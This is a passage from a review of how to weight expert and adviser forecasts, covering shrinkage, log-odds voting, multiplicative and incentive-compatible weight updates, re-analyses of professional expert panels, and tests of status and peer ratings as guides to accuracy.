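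The best value of a depends on how much the advisers differ and how long their track record is. With variances of 1 and 9, the best value is 93%, so the aggregator should rely almost entirely on the estimated weights. The aggregator can't calculate that value without knowing the true variances, but it can choose one that worked well on held-out questions. The blended weights that Tiwari and colleagues used are another example of shrinkage.

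Weights can also shrink towards the advisers' track records. Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, choose weights that balance each adviser's record against how far their current forecast is from everyone else's. The simplest version finds the weights wᵢ, none negative and adding up to one, that minimise

Σ wᵢ²(xᵢ − x̄)² + λ Σ (wᵢ − hᵢ)²

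Here xᵢ is an adviser's current forecast, x̄ is the average forecast and hᵢ is the weight that the adviser's record alone would justify. The first sum penalises giving weight to outliers, and the second penalises weights that differ from hᵢ. λ sets the balance between them.

Suppose three advisers forecast 10, 12 and 20, and their track records give them weights of 20%, 20% and 60%. The third adviser has the best record but is also the outlier. When λ is zero, the records don't count. The third adviser gets only 8% of the weight, and the combined forecast is 12.3. When λ is 50, the third adviser gets 43% and the forecast is 14.9. As λ grows, the weights approach the track-record weights and the forecast approaches 16.4.

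Distance from the crowd is a weak sign of error, because an outlier may know something that the others don't. Su and colleagues acknowledge this, which is one reason they include the track record. They choose λ by replaying past periods in order and keeping the value that gave the best forecasts.

They tested the method on forecasts of Walmart sales from a public competition, using 21 days of forecasts to set the weights and the next seven days to score them. Averaging six versions of the method cut the error by 2% to 6% compared with the simple average, depending on how many teams they combined. With 20 teams and only 21 days of history, unrestricted regression weights produced more than six times the error of the simple average.

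In a US survey of economic forecasters, the method cut the error by 4.1% for GDP growth, 5.7% for changes in unemployment and 2.5% for inflation. Three other methods, which set weights from past performance alone, did worse than the simple average in eight of nine comparisons. Su and colleagues suggest that past performance was a less reliable guide because forecasters kept joining and leaving the survey. The gains are modest, but they support using track records to adjust a stable starting point rather than to set the weights entirely.

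### Weights for yes-or-no votes

When advisers answer only yes or no, the best weights depend on how often each one is right. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, give an adviser with accuracy p a weight of

w = ln(p / (1 − p))

Nitzan and Paroush had proved the same result in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). The group adds up the weights on each side and chooses the side with the larger total. The result follows from Bayes' rule. If yes and no are equally likely at first, a yes vote from an adviser who is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds of yes by nine. Each independent vote multiplies the odds by its own factor, so the logarithms of those factors add up.

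Take three advisers with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. A majority vote is right when the best adviser and at least one other are right, or when the best is wrong and both others are right:

0.9 × (1 − 0.4²) + 0.1 × 0.6² = 0.792

The majority is therefore right 79% of the time, while the best adviser alone is right 90% of the time. The log-odds weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41, so the two weaker advisers cannot outvote the best one. *Are two better than one* states that, in general, majority rule among three voters beats following the best voter only if any two of the weights add up to more than the third.

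Weaker advisers are useful in a different group. Shapley and Grofman consider five voters with accuracies of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. The best voter alone is right 90% of the time, a simple majority 87.7% and the weighted vote 92.7%. The weighted vote follows the two best voters when they agree and the majority of the other three when they disagree.

The exact weights often don't matter. In this group, giving the two best voters a third of the weight each and the others a ninth each always produces the same decision as the exact weights would. An aggregator only needs weights accurate enough to identify which combinations of voters should win.

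As with estimates of quantities, the aggregator has to know how accurate people are. An adviser who is right 70% of the time should get a weight of 0.85. On a 10-question test, that adviser could easily score 6 or 8, which would give weights of 0.41 or 1.39. An adviser with a perfect score would get an infinite weight and overrule everyone else.

Manfredi (2026), in *Endogenous Epistemic Weighting under Heterogeneous Information*, deals with this by adding a small constant ε to the top and bottom of the fraction. If ε is 0.05, a perfect score gives a weight of 3.04 and a score of 90% gives 1.85. Manfredi proves that weights that rise with accuracy within limits improve the average quality of the votes' combined signal. He shows gains in the group's accuracy only in numerical examples, and he doesn't address advisers who try to game the test.

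Log-odds weighting also assumes that votes are independent. Suppose three advisers are each right 70% of the time but always copy one another, and a fourth is right 80% of the time. The formula gives the three a total weight of 2.54 and the fourth 1.39, so the three always win. But they supply only one opinion, which deserves a weight of 0.85, so the group would do better to follow the fourth adviser. Shapley and Grofman suggest grouping voters whose errors are related, finding the best rule within each group, and then weighting each group as a single voter. This method could also apply to language models, which often make similar mistakes.

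Theory offers very little if the aggregator knows nothing about the experts or how their information is related. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Chen, Peng and Tang, 2026) compares rules for combining two probability forecasts with an ideal aggregator who knows everything the experts know. If the experts' information is independent given the true state of the world, a log-odds rule has a squared error at most 0.0255 above the ideal, and no rule can guarantee a gap smaller than 0.0234. But if their information can be correlated in any way, no rule has a better worst case than answering 50% every time.

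Two people each see a different coin toss and must estimate the probability that the coins match. Each can only say 50%, although together they know the answer, and no formula can recover it from their two forecasts. Real panels are rarely this extreme, but the example shows that any useful pooling rule has to assume something about how the advisers' information overlaps.

### Learning weights as answers arrive

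An aggregator who sees a steady stream of questions can update the weights after every answer. Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012), in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, describe a family of methods that computer scientists and economists have rediscovered many times. Every adviser starts with a weight of 1. After each question, the aggregator updates every weight:

new weight = old weight × (1 − η × loss)

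The loss could be the Brier score, and η is a learning rate of at most 0.5. Hedge, a closely related method, multiplies the weight by exp(−η × loss) instead. To combine the forecasts, the aggregator divides each weight by the total.

Suppose three advisers have Brier scores of 0.04, 0.25 and 0.64 on the first question, and η is 0.5. Their weights become 0.98, 0.875 and 0.68, or 39%, 35% and 27% of the total. Advisers who keep doing badly lose influence quickly because the penalties multiply.

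The method has a guarantee about regret, which is how much worse the aggregator does than the best single adviser would have done. With n advisers and losses between 0 and 1, the aggregator's total loss is at most

(1 + η) × the best adviser's total loss + ln(n) / η

The guarantee doesn't depend on how the outcomes or the advisers' errors arise. It holds even if the errors are correlated or an opponent chooses the outcomes to make the aggregator score as badly as possible. Suppose the best of 10 advisers averages a Brier score of 0.10 over 1,000 questions. If η is 0.15, the aggregator averages at most 0.130, without knowing in advance which adviser is best.

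The guarantee is weak when an aggregator has only a few dozen scored answers. With 50 questions and η at 0.5, the limit is 0.242, barely better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. This is a worst case, and results are usually better.

The guarantee also compares the aggregator only with the best single adviser, and the average of all the advisers can be much more accurate than that adviser. Suppose two advisers have independent errors with variances of 1 and 1.2. Their simple average has an error variance of 0.55. Multiplicative weights with a fixed η would eventually give nearly all the weight to the slightly better adviser, and the variance would rise towards 1. The aggregator would nearly match the best adviser, as guaranteed, but do much worse than equal weights.

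Arora and colleagues extend the guarantee to fixed mixtures of advisers, but the extended guarantee uses the average of the advisers' losses. It therefore doesn't account for the benefit of averaging, which comes from the loss of the averaged forecast. Adding the equal-weight average to the list as an extra adviser fixes this, because the guarantee then covers that forecast. Going from 10 advisers to 11 raises ln(n) only from 2.30 to 2.40.

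### Advisers who want more weight

Performance weights can give advisers a reason to misreport. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) cites a forecasting project that rewarded the top 2% of its members with benefits such as paid conference travel. It also mentions FiveThirtyEight, a website that publicly rated pollsters and gave better-rated ones more influence on its election forecasts. In both cases, a forecaster's standing depended on how others did.

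Prizes for the top performers can give forecasters a strong incentive to exaggerate their confidence. Suppose 100 people all believe an event has a 60% chance, and the most accurate forecast wins a prize. If everyone reports 60%, they all tie, but one person who reports 100% instead has a 60% chance of winning outright.

Multiplicative weights create a subtler incentive to misreport, even with a strictly proper rule such as the Brier score. In an example from Freeman and colleagues, one expert believes an event has a 50% chance while all the others say 0%. If the event happens, the others lose weight, so whatever weight the first expert keeps is a larger share of the total. That expert therefore gains by forecasting more than 50%, which preserves more weight if the event happens. With three experts and η at 0.5, the best report is about 53%, which raises the expert's expected share by only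 about 0.02 percentage points.

Freeman and colleagues remove it with a different update, which they call Weighted-Score Update:

new share = old share × (1 − η × (own loss − weighted average loss))

The new shares add up to one without being divided by their total. Each expert's share falls linearly as their own loss rises, so under a strictly proper scoring rule, experts maximize their expected share by reporting what they believe. With the three Brier scores from the earlier example, the new shares are 38%, 34% and 28%, almost the same as before. The total regret over T questions with K experts is at most 2√(T ln K). On data from a FiveThirtyEight prediction contest, this method did almost as well as ordinary multiplicative weights.

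The guarantee can mean less when experts don't report their true beliefs. *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (2024) explains that a truthful method competes with the expert who has the best beliefs, not just the one who gives the best reports. If experts shade their forecasts, an aggregator could match the best report and still do much worse than the best expert could have done by reporting honestly.

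The same idea applies if the aggregator can consult only one expert at a time. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) gives the example of inviting one weather forecaster from a pool each day, and again uses updates that are linear in the loss to keep the forecasters honest. Learning is slower in this setting because the aggregator doesn't see what the other experts would have said. Freeman and colleagues prove a regret limit that grows with T^(2/3) for their version of this setting, compared with √T for full information.

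These schemes assume that experts care only about their weight on the next question. An expert who plans further ahead might accept a loss now to gain influence later. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (2023) describes a standard algorithm that keeps such experts nearly truthful. Over T questions, they have no reason to misreport by more than an amount proportional to 1/√T. *No-regret incentive-compatible online learning under exact truthfulness with non-myopic experts* (2025) seeks to make them exactly truthful.

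Weighted-Score Update rewards experts for their own accuracy, so it gives them no reason to seek out information that the others lack. An expert who copies the best forecaster gets the same score as that forecaster but adds no new information to the combined forecast.

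## Re-analyses of professional expert panels

Whether unequal weights help in practice depends on how much real experts differ and whether a short test can reveal those differences. Most of the evidence on both points comes from professional panels that used the classical model, because other researchers can re-analyse each panel's scored seed questions.

### The TU Delft database

Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, reviewed 45 professional expert panels. Clients had commissioned these panels and approved their results. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report that these early panels had 4 to 77 experts and 5 to 55 seed questions.

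The most direct test of the weights would use the target questions, but their answers almost never become known. Clients hire experts because nobody has the data. Colson and Cooke (2018) report in *Expert Elicitation* that the answers later became known for only two of the 45 panels, and for none of the 33 panels they collected from 2006 to 2015.

Nine experts on a Great Lakes panel estimated what fishing and other benefits the lakes would have provided if ocean-going ships had never brought in invasive species. No one can observe that world, so the 13 seed questions asked about the real one. One asked for the weight of fish landed in 2006, a figure US agencies had not yet published.

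The experts' calibration scores on these seeds ranged from 0.45 to less than 0.00000001. The equal-weight pool scored 0.044, while the performance-weighted pool, which relied on only two of the nine experts, scored 0.93. On the target questions the two pools gave similar medians. The equal-weight pool's 90% ranges were 34% wider on average, but nobody knows which pool's ranges were better.

Cooke and Goossens compared performance weights with equal weights on the seed questions, and performance weights did better. The test was in-sample, which favoured performance weights because the same questions were used to set the weights and to score them. The later dispute is about how to divide the seed questions into a training set, which determines the weights, and a test set, which scores them.

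### Leaving out one question at a time

Clemen raised the out-of-sample question in 2008. He removed one seed, recomputed the weights from the others, used them to predict the missing answer, and repeated this for every seed. He then scored all the predictions together. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 panels. A coin toss for each panel would produce at least 9 wins about 21% of the time. Cooke checked half of these results and confirmed them, but noted that Clemen hadn't said how he chose the 14 panels.

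Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng then ran the same kind of test twice. In 2008 they found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 panels, but in 2009 they found no significant difference across 40. Cooke (2013) points out in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* that even their in-sample scores differ a lot from those in the original studies. Lin and Cheng also did not report checking their program against Excalibur, the standard software for the method. The conflict could therefore come from the choice of panels or from the programming.

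Cooke's main objection is that leaving out one question is biased against performance weights. In his example, one expert puts a coin's chance of heads at 80% and another puts it at 20%. The aggregator weights each expert by the likelihood of the observed tosses under that expert's forecast. After five heads and five tails, the two likelihoods are equal, so each expert gets half the weight and the combined forecast is 50%. Performance weights and equal weights are identical here, so a fair test should show a tie.

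Now leave out one tail. The remaining tosses are five heads and four tails, which are four times as likely under the first expert's forecast as under the second's. The weights become 80% and 20%, and the pool's chance of heads is

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

The test then scores this pool on the omitted tail, to which it gives only a 32% chance. Leaving out a head makes the pool favor tails instead, so it favors the wrong outcome every time. Over all ten tosses, the likelihood under performance weights is (0.32/0.5)¹⁰, or about 1%, of the likelihood under equal weights.

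The example is correct, but it uses the least favourable record possible. If the coin is fair, the two weighting schemes are tied only after an exactly even record. On that record, the leave-one-out test gives performance weights a Brier score of 0.46, against 0.25 for equal weights. Other records make performance weights look better. Averaged over every possible sequence of ten tosses, their leave-one-out score is 0.31, exactly the score that weights based on nine tosses would get on a fresh toss. The bias therefore cancels out over many datasets when the score is a simple average over questions.

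The classical model's calibration score instead evaluates the whole set of predictions at once and penalises a run of errors very heavily. In Cooke's second example, which uses this score, performance and equal weights again coincide, but the leave-one-out test lowers the score of the performance weights by a factor of more than 100. His objection to Clemen's test is therefore fair, but it doesn't show how large the bias was in real panels.

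In real panels, weights can change a lot when one seed is removed. In a European and American study of how radioactive material disperses in the air, two of the eight experts received 77% and 23% of the weight when all 23 seeds were used. When Cooke removed one seed at a time, the first expert's weight ranged from 41% to 100% and the second's from 0% to 59%.

### Larger test sets

In his 2008 reply to Clemen, Cooke instead split the seeds in half, set weights on each half and tested them on the other. He did this for the 13 readable panels with at least 16 seeds. Performance weights had the higher combined score (calibration times information) in 20 of 26 tests. He put the probability of so many wins by chance at 0.0012.

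That figure treats the two tests from each panel as independent, although they involve the same experts and questions. Performance weights won both tests in nine panels, lost both in two and split the other two. Nine wins against two would happen by chance about 3% of the time. Some of the wins also mean little. In a panel on soil, both pools had calibration scores of 0.001 or lower, and performance weights won only because their distributions were slightly narrower.

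Half-splits have a milder form of the bias in the coin example. If an expert missed six questions and only one is in the training half, the other five must be in the test half. An expert who looks good in training therefore tends to look bad in the test. Cooke calls this straddling and says nobody has measured its effect on real panels.

Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014) tested every way to split a panel's seed questions into a training set and a test set, so they did not have to choose one. A panel with ten seeds has 1,022 possible splits, and one with 17 has 131,070. For each split, they set weights on the training set and scored both pools on the remaining questions. Performance weights had the higher average score in 45 of 62 panels, or 73%.

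Eggstaff and his colleagues had split the panels with the most seeds into parts to save computing time, so some of the 62 were parts of the same panel. Colson and Cooke removed these parts, along with panels that also appeared in their own newer data. Performance weights were ahead in 31 of the 40 that remained. Colson and Cooke also corrected some small errors in the program, after which its results matched Excalibur's exactly.

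### The 33 later panels

Colson and Cooke used the corrected program on 33 panels from 2006 to March 2015. Each had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seeds. The panels were better funded and documented than the early ones, and their topics included volcanoes, air traffic control, sea-level rise and hospital procedures.

In-sample, the performance-weighted pool's combined score averaged 3.36 times the equal-weight pool's. (This and the other averages of ratios are geometric means, so ratios of 2 and one-half average to 1.) Even using only the best expert in each panel gave 1.84 times the equal-weight score. These figures are for optimised global weights.

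The out-of-sample advantage was much smaller. The table shows how it varied with the share of seeds in the training set.

| Share of seeds used to set the weights | Performance-weight score divided by equal-weight score | Panels where performance weights were ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.22 | 22 of 33 |
| 30% | 1.25 | 20 of 33 |
| 50% | 1.28 | 22 of 33 |
| 70% | 1.38 | 26 of 33 |
| 80% | 1.44 | 26 of 33 |
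| 90% | 1.53 | 25 of 33 |

Colson and Cooke prefer the 80% split because, with that many training seeds, the weights are fairly stable and resemble those a real study would use. If the two schemes were equally good, performance weights would come out ahead in 26 or more of 33 panels only about once in 1,000 times.

This calculation assumes that the panels are independent. They had different experts, but six of them covered the same subject, the effect of grants on child health insurance enrolment, and performance weights did better in all six. Without those six, performance weights did better in 20 of 27 panels, which would still happen by chance only about 1% of the time.

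Cooke and colleagues later extended the data to 49 panels, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. Performance weights did better in 42 of the panels on the 80% split, and the average ratio rose to 1.63.

### Narrower ranges, worse calibration

In the 33 panels with 80% of seeds used for training, the performance-weighted pool had a higher combined score only because its distributions were narrower. Its calibration score was about 75% of the equal-weight pool's, while its information score was about twice as high. Multiplying 0.75 by 2 gives 1.5, close to the overall ratio of 1.44.

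Cooke and colleagues say that doubling the information score roughly corresponds to halving the width of the 90% range. For a flood planner, a range of 3 to 4 metres is much more useful than one of 2.5 to 4.5 metres, provided that such ranges contain the true value about 90% of the time. The drop in the average calibration score, from 0.54 to 0.43 across the 49 panels, is harder to interpret because the score is a p-value. Cooke and colleagues consider the drop modest.

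Simulations in Cooke's 2013 paper help interpret these numbers by giving the average score of forecasters whose 90% ranges actually contain the truth 90%, 80% or 60% of the time. The table shows his results for five and ten test questions. It also applies the same formula to two questions, the size of the test set when a panel has ten seeds and uses 80% of them for training.

| How often the 90% ranges contain the truth | Average score, 2 questions | 5 questions | 10 questions |
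|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 80% | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| 60% | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

A well-calibrated pool would average about 0.54 on such short tests. The performance-weighted pool's average of 0.43 suggests that its 90% ranges contained the true value perhaps 75% to 80% of the time. This is a rough estimate, because the test sets varied in size and a tendency to guess too high or too low would also reduce the score. Cooke calculated that telling a perfectly calibrated pool from one with 80% coverage would take about 75 panels with five test questions each.

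The table also shows a problem with the 80% split. A very short test can barely detect overconfidence, but it still rewards narrow ranges in full. Suppose one pool is perfectly calibrated, and another is severely overconfident, with 60% coverage, but has twice the information score. The overconfident pool's combined score is 0.59 times the other pool's on ten test questions, 0.92 times on five, and about 1.2 times on two.

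A Nebraska panel in Colson and Cooke's own data is a counterexample to their argument that the weaker test affects both pools equally and so leaves the ratio unchanged. On all ten seeds, the performance-weighted pool had a calibration score of 0.03, against 0.37 for equal weights, and its combined score was about one-fifth of the equal-weight pool's, even though the test was in-sample. Yet on the 80% split, with two test questions at a time, its combined score was 1.73 times that of equal weights.

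The rise from 1.22 to 1.53 in the earlier table may therefore reflect weaker tests as well as better weights. Half-splits are less affected by this problem, and performance weights still did better in them, by a factor of 1.28 on average and in 22 of 33 panels. The 1.28 figure is probably a more realistic estimate of the advantage. The probability of at least 22 wins by chance is about 4%.

Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the user. Someone choosing the most likely of several outcomes may gain from the narrower distribution, but an engineer setting the height of a dam needs an accurate 95% quantile and may prefer the wider, better-calibrated distribution.

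### Why some panels did better than others

Colson and Cooke compare Biol_Agent, a panel in which performance weights did well, with San Diego, the panel in which they did worst. In Biol_Agent, 12 experts judged how people respond to different doses of biological weapons. In San Diego, eight experts judged the effectiveness of surgical procedures. Both panels looked good in-sample.

| | Biol_Agent | San Diego |
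|---|---|---|
| Combined score in-sample, equal weights | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| Combined score in-sample, performance weights | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| Combined score in-sample, best single expert | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Calibration score of that expert | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Out-of-sample ratio, 80% split | 2.01 | 0.44 |

In the Biol_Agent panel, the best expert did nearly as well as the weighted pool, and adding training questions generally increased the advantage of performance weights. In the San Diego panel, performance weights did worse than equal weights for every size of training set.

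Colson and Cooke say little about the causes, but the scores suggest one. The San Diego pool had an excellent in-sample calibration score of 0.88, although its best expert scored only 0.03. The experts' errors must have offset each other on those ten questions under that particular set of weights, and there was little reason to expect the same on other questions. San Diego's equal-weight pool was also more informative than the weighted one, so performance weights lacked their usual advantage.

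A panel on the repair of obstetric fistula, a childbirth injury, supports the same conclusion. All eight experts scored poorly on the full set of ten seed questions. When Cooke set the weights from only one or two seeds, performance weights beat equal weights in 38% of cases. He suggests that an expert could get a lucky score on those few questions, receive most of the weight and then do badly on the rest. In a panel on Asian carp with 15 seeds, performance weights beat equal weights in 92% of cases under the same procedure.

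Across the 33 panels, the best expert's calibration score was the strongest predictor of the out-of-sample advantage, with a rank correlation of 0.50. The average ratio was 1.54 when that score was above 0.05 and 1.14 when it was below. The number of experts and the number of seeds had almost no relationship with the result. An analyst can check the best expert's score before deciding whether to use performance weights, and there is little reason to use them if no expert on the panel is well calibrated.

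### Distance from the true value

All of these comparisons measure the method's performance with the same score it uses to set weights. A sceptic could reasonably ask for a different test, such as whether the pool's median is closer to the true value.

The first re-analysis, a 1996 Delft study that Cooke mentions, found no significant difference between performance-weighted and equal-weight pools in how close their medians were to the truth. Cooke doesn't regard this as a failure, because the method aims for good distributions rather than good point estimates.

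Eggstaff and his colleagues later found that the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth in 74% of 75 million out-of-sample predictions. This is the best evidence against the sceptic, because it uses an outside measure on questions that did not set the weights. But the predictions overlap heavily. The largest panels had 22 seed questions, and one panel of that size can be split in 4.2 million ways, which produces about 46 million predictions of the same 22 answers. A few large panels must therefore dominate the total, so the 74% is weak evidence of how often a typical panel would benefit.

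*Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) measures the size of the errors in the 49 panels. It reports that three methods were 58%, 43% and 29% closer to the truth than the simplest method, an equal-weight average of the experts' medians.

| Method | Baseline error divided by this method's error | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|
| Merge the distributions with performance weights, then take the median | 1.58 | 37% |
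| Average the experts' medians with performance weights | 1.43 | 30% |
| Merge the distributions with equal weights, then take the median | 1.29 | 22% |

"58% closer" means the baseline error was 1.58 times as large, so the error fell by 37%. The journal version revised the first and third ratios to 1.65 and 1.46, which is where the 65% and 46% improvements mentioned earlier come from. Those correspond to error reductions of 39% and 32%.

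As with the Salmonella estimates, much of the gain comes from merging whole distributions rather than averaging medians. Cooke and colleagues give an example of two experts with equally wide, skewed distributions whose medians are 1 and 9. The average of the medians is 5, but the median of the merged distribution is 3, because 3 is halfway between 1 and 9 on a logarithmic scale. When experts disagree by large factors, averaging their medians gives the highest one too much influence.

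Comparing the first and third rows isolates the effect of the weights, since both methods merge distributions. Performance weights reduced the error by about 18% in the 2019 version and 12% in the published one. These results also appear to be in-sample, so the benefit on new questions is probably smaller. In the published data, 94 of 569 performance-weighted medians were within 10% of the true value, compared with 81 for equal weights.

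The choice of pooling rule also matters for ranges. When Colson and Cooke averaged the experts' 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles with equal weights, the calibration score was below 0.05 in 18 of the 33 panels. When they merged the experts' distributions with equal weights instead, the lowest score in any panel was 0.04. An aggregator without seed questions can therefore avoid a serious error by merging distributions instead of averaging quantiles.

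### Whether the differences between experts are chance

Performance weights can help only if some experts are consistently better than others. Of 320 experts in the 33 later panels, only 87 had a calibration score above 0.05, and about a third scored below 0.0001. But with ten questions each, some experts will do much better than others by luck.

Cooke and colleagues tested this by scrambling the panels. For a panel with 15 experts and ten seed questions, a computer creates an artificial expert by randomly drawing one of the 15 answers to each question. It creates each further artificial expert from the remaining answers until none are left. If the differences between the real experts were only luck, the scrambled panel should look much like the original. If one expert was overconfident throughout, scrambling spreads those bad answers across the panel and the extreme scores disappear.

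Cooke and colleagues scrambled each of the 49 panels 1,000 times. In 20 panels, the experts' average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the scrambled versions. Luck alone would produce that result in two or three panels, and the probability of it doing so in 20 or more is less than one in a trillion. They estimate that the differences might still be pure chance in about a fifth of the panels.

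The lowest scores departed from chance even more than the highest. Consistently bad experts were easier to detect than consistently good ones.

Cooke and colleagues also consider this a stronger test of equal weighting than splitting the seeds, because they think equal weights can do at least as well as track-record weights only if the differences between experts are random. That doesn't follow, because weights estimated from a short record can fail to beat equal weights even when the experts really differ. The scrambling test shows that the experts differ in skill, but only an out-of-sample test can show whether the weights make good use of those differences.

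This test can also give the wrong result when the answers to several seed questions share a cause. Scrambling would break up a run of successes that came from one lucky guess, so the test would count the run as lasting skill.

### The dispute over seed questions

Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, argue that unequal weights are unlikely to bring significant benefits, mainly because reliable and valid measures of expertise are hard to construct. A measure is unreliable if a different set of questions would rank the experts differently. It is invalid if it consistently measures something else, such as skill at stating 90% ranges, when the client needs someone who understands the subject.

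Cooke's reply, *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), objects that the critics' evaluation did not use the extensive public data on expert performance. This is a good answer on reliability, and the later scrambling results strengthen it by showing that experts' scores are fairly consistent from one seed question to another.

Splitting the seeds is a weaker answer on validity because it can only show that performance on some seeds predicts performance on others. In the Great Lakes panel, it could show that an expert who was good at estimating 2006 fish catches was also good at estimating that year's spending on sport fishing, but not that the same expert was good at imagining the lakes without invasive species. The more the targets differ from the seeds, the less evidence the database provides about how well experts estimate them.

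Bolger and Rowe responded with *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015), arguing in the subtitle that only experimental evidence will determine whether differential weighting is useful. One suitable experiment would use one kind of question to set the experts' weights and test those weights on another kind whose answers become known later. Researchers would need to choose both sets of questions in advance and include enough test questions to detect overconfidence.

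In *Our Knowledge of the World is Often Not Simple*, the decision analyst Granger Morgan (2015) questions whether experts' answers need combining at all. He shares some of Bolger and Rowe's reservations about seed questions but rejects their argument for giving policymakers a single representation of an uncertain quantity. If half the panel expects sea level to rise by 20 centimetres and the other half expects a metre, a planner may learn more from seeing both groups' estimates than from any weighted average.

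## Tests of status, peer ratings and discussion

Writing and scoring seed questions takes work, and many panels skip them. Whoever combines the answers may then rely on titles, publications and reputation, or let the experts talk until they agree. Several studies have tested these alternatives on experts who also answered questions with known answers.

### Peer ratings in six workshops

Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 people from fields such as public health, biosecurity and ecology. Their relevant experience ranged from none to 40 years or more. After brief introductions, participants privately rated themselves and everyone else from 0 to 10 on how well they expected each person to do on a test. A person's status was the average rating they got from the others.

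The test had five to ten factual questions. Participants answered alone, saw the group's answers, usually discussed them, and then answered again in private. Their accuracy score measured how far their best guesses were from the truth, on a scale that limited how much one wild guess could affect the score.

People broadly agreed on who would do well. In every workshop, peer ratings rose with years of experience, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.84. Their link with publications and qualifications was less consistent. The table shows how peer ratings compared with self-ratings and with accuracy. A positive number in the last two columns means better-regarded people were more accurate.

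| Workshop | People | Self-rating and peer rating | Peer rating and accuracy, before discussion | Peer rating and accuracy, after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity and quarantine | 21 | 0.68 | 0.39 | −0.12 |
| Animal and plant biosecurity | 24 | 0.68 | −0.22 | 0.01 |
| Frog biology | 13 | 0.85 | −0.19 | 0.47 |
| Public health | 25 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Risk analysis | 20 | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
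| Weed ecology | 14 | 0.94 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

None of the correlations with accuracy was statistically significant, and Burgman and colleagues conclude that status is a poor guide to performance. But the groups were too small to detect a weak relationship, since a correlation among 20 people has to reach about 0.44 to be significant. Combining the six workshops, with more weight on the larger ones, gives a correlation of about 0.18 after discussion, with a 95% interval from roughly zero to 0.36. Status therefore probably carried a little information, but it explained only about 3% of the variation in accuracy.

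The real link between status and lasting skill may be somewhat stronger, because a test of five to ten questions measures skill badly. If half the variation in scores was luck, the correlation would be about 0.26, which is still too weak to pick out the best person in a room.

Burgman and colleagues also compared the best-regarded person in each workshop with the group average. The average did about as well or better in five workshops and slightly worse in the sixth. This comparison favours the group because it uses the person's answers from before discussion and the group's from after.

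### Fame and citations

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found a similar pattern in political forecasting. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected forecasts over about two decades from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Having a doctorate, long experience or access to classified information made almost no difference to their accuracy. Specialists did little better than people forecasting outside their own field.

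The experts the media consulted most tended to be more overconfident than their less famous colleagues. Tetlock's explanation was that audiences like bold predictions with a simple story behind them, and that the people who make such predictions are often wrong. An aggregator that weights advisers by how often they appear in the news could therefore do worse than one that weights them equally.

Citations are a more specialised measure of status, since they come from other researchers. In *On the Performance of Social Network and Likelihood Based Expert Weighting Schemes*, Cooke, ElSaadany and Huang (2008) tested citation-based weights on seven panels from a European and American study of nuclear accidents. They weighted each expert by how many of the other panel members' papers cited that expert, excluding self-citations. The table gives each pool's combined score (calibration times information,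 higher is better).

| Panel | Citation weights | Equal weights | Performance weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early health effects | 0.0005 | 0.015 | 0.17 |
| Internal dose | 0.043 | 0.058 | 0.64 |
| Soil and plants | 0.00000008 | 0.00000007 | 0.0000014 |
| Animals | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| Wet deposition | 0.089 | 0.002 | 0.10 |
| Dry deposition | 0.061 | 0.0003 | 0.12 |
| Atmospheric dispersion | 0.12 | 0.064 | 0.38 |

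Performance weights have the highest score in every row, but their scores are in-sample. Comparing citation weights with equal weights is fairer, because neither used the answers. Citation weights scored higher in five of the seven panels. One of those five results, on soil and plants, is uninformative because every pool failed badly there. The two largest leads, on wet and dry deposition, came from two halves of one panel with a single set of citation counts.

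Citation weights also failed badly once, on early health effects. They cut the pool's calibration score from 0.092 to 0.002, because the most-cited experts tended to do worst on the seed questions. Cooke and colleagues call the overall results mixed, which seems right.

### Self-ratings and confidence

In Burgman's workshops, self-ratings and peer ratings had an overall correlation of 0.85. People rated themselves slightly lower than their peers rated them, and the gap was smaller for people of higher status. Both ratings probably drew on the same facts about experience and qualifications, so an aggregator would have learned little more from both than from one.

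Self-ratings may be more useful when they concern a specific skill. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (2023) describes a study in which people forecast whether published research findings would hold up when repeated. Education, publications and experience did not predict accuracy, but numeracy test scores and self-rated expertise in statistics correlated moderately with it. More accurate participants were also more likely to say that a research claim was outside their expertise. These analyses were exploratory, so they need repeating.

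In one very small study, how well self-ratings matched performance depended on what people rated themselves on. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, worked with three specialists on a trial of a new test for motor neurone disease. One specialist claimed full marks for knowledge of both the new test and the existing one, but scored worst on ten seed questions. The specialist who scored best had given the highest self-rating for knowledge of the disease but the lowest for both tests.

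Confidence in a particular answer can be measured by how narrow a range someone gives. Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, looked at 53 people who had each forecast at least 20 geopolitical events. Those who gave narrower ranges around their probabilities were not significantly more accurate or better calibrated, so giving them more weight would not have reliably improved the combined forecasts.

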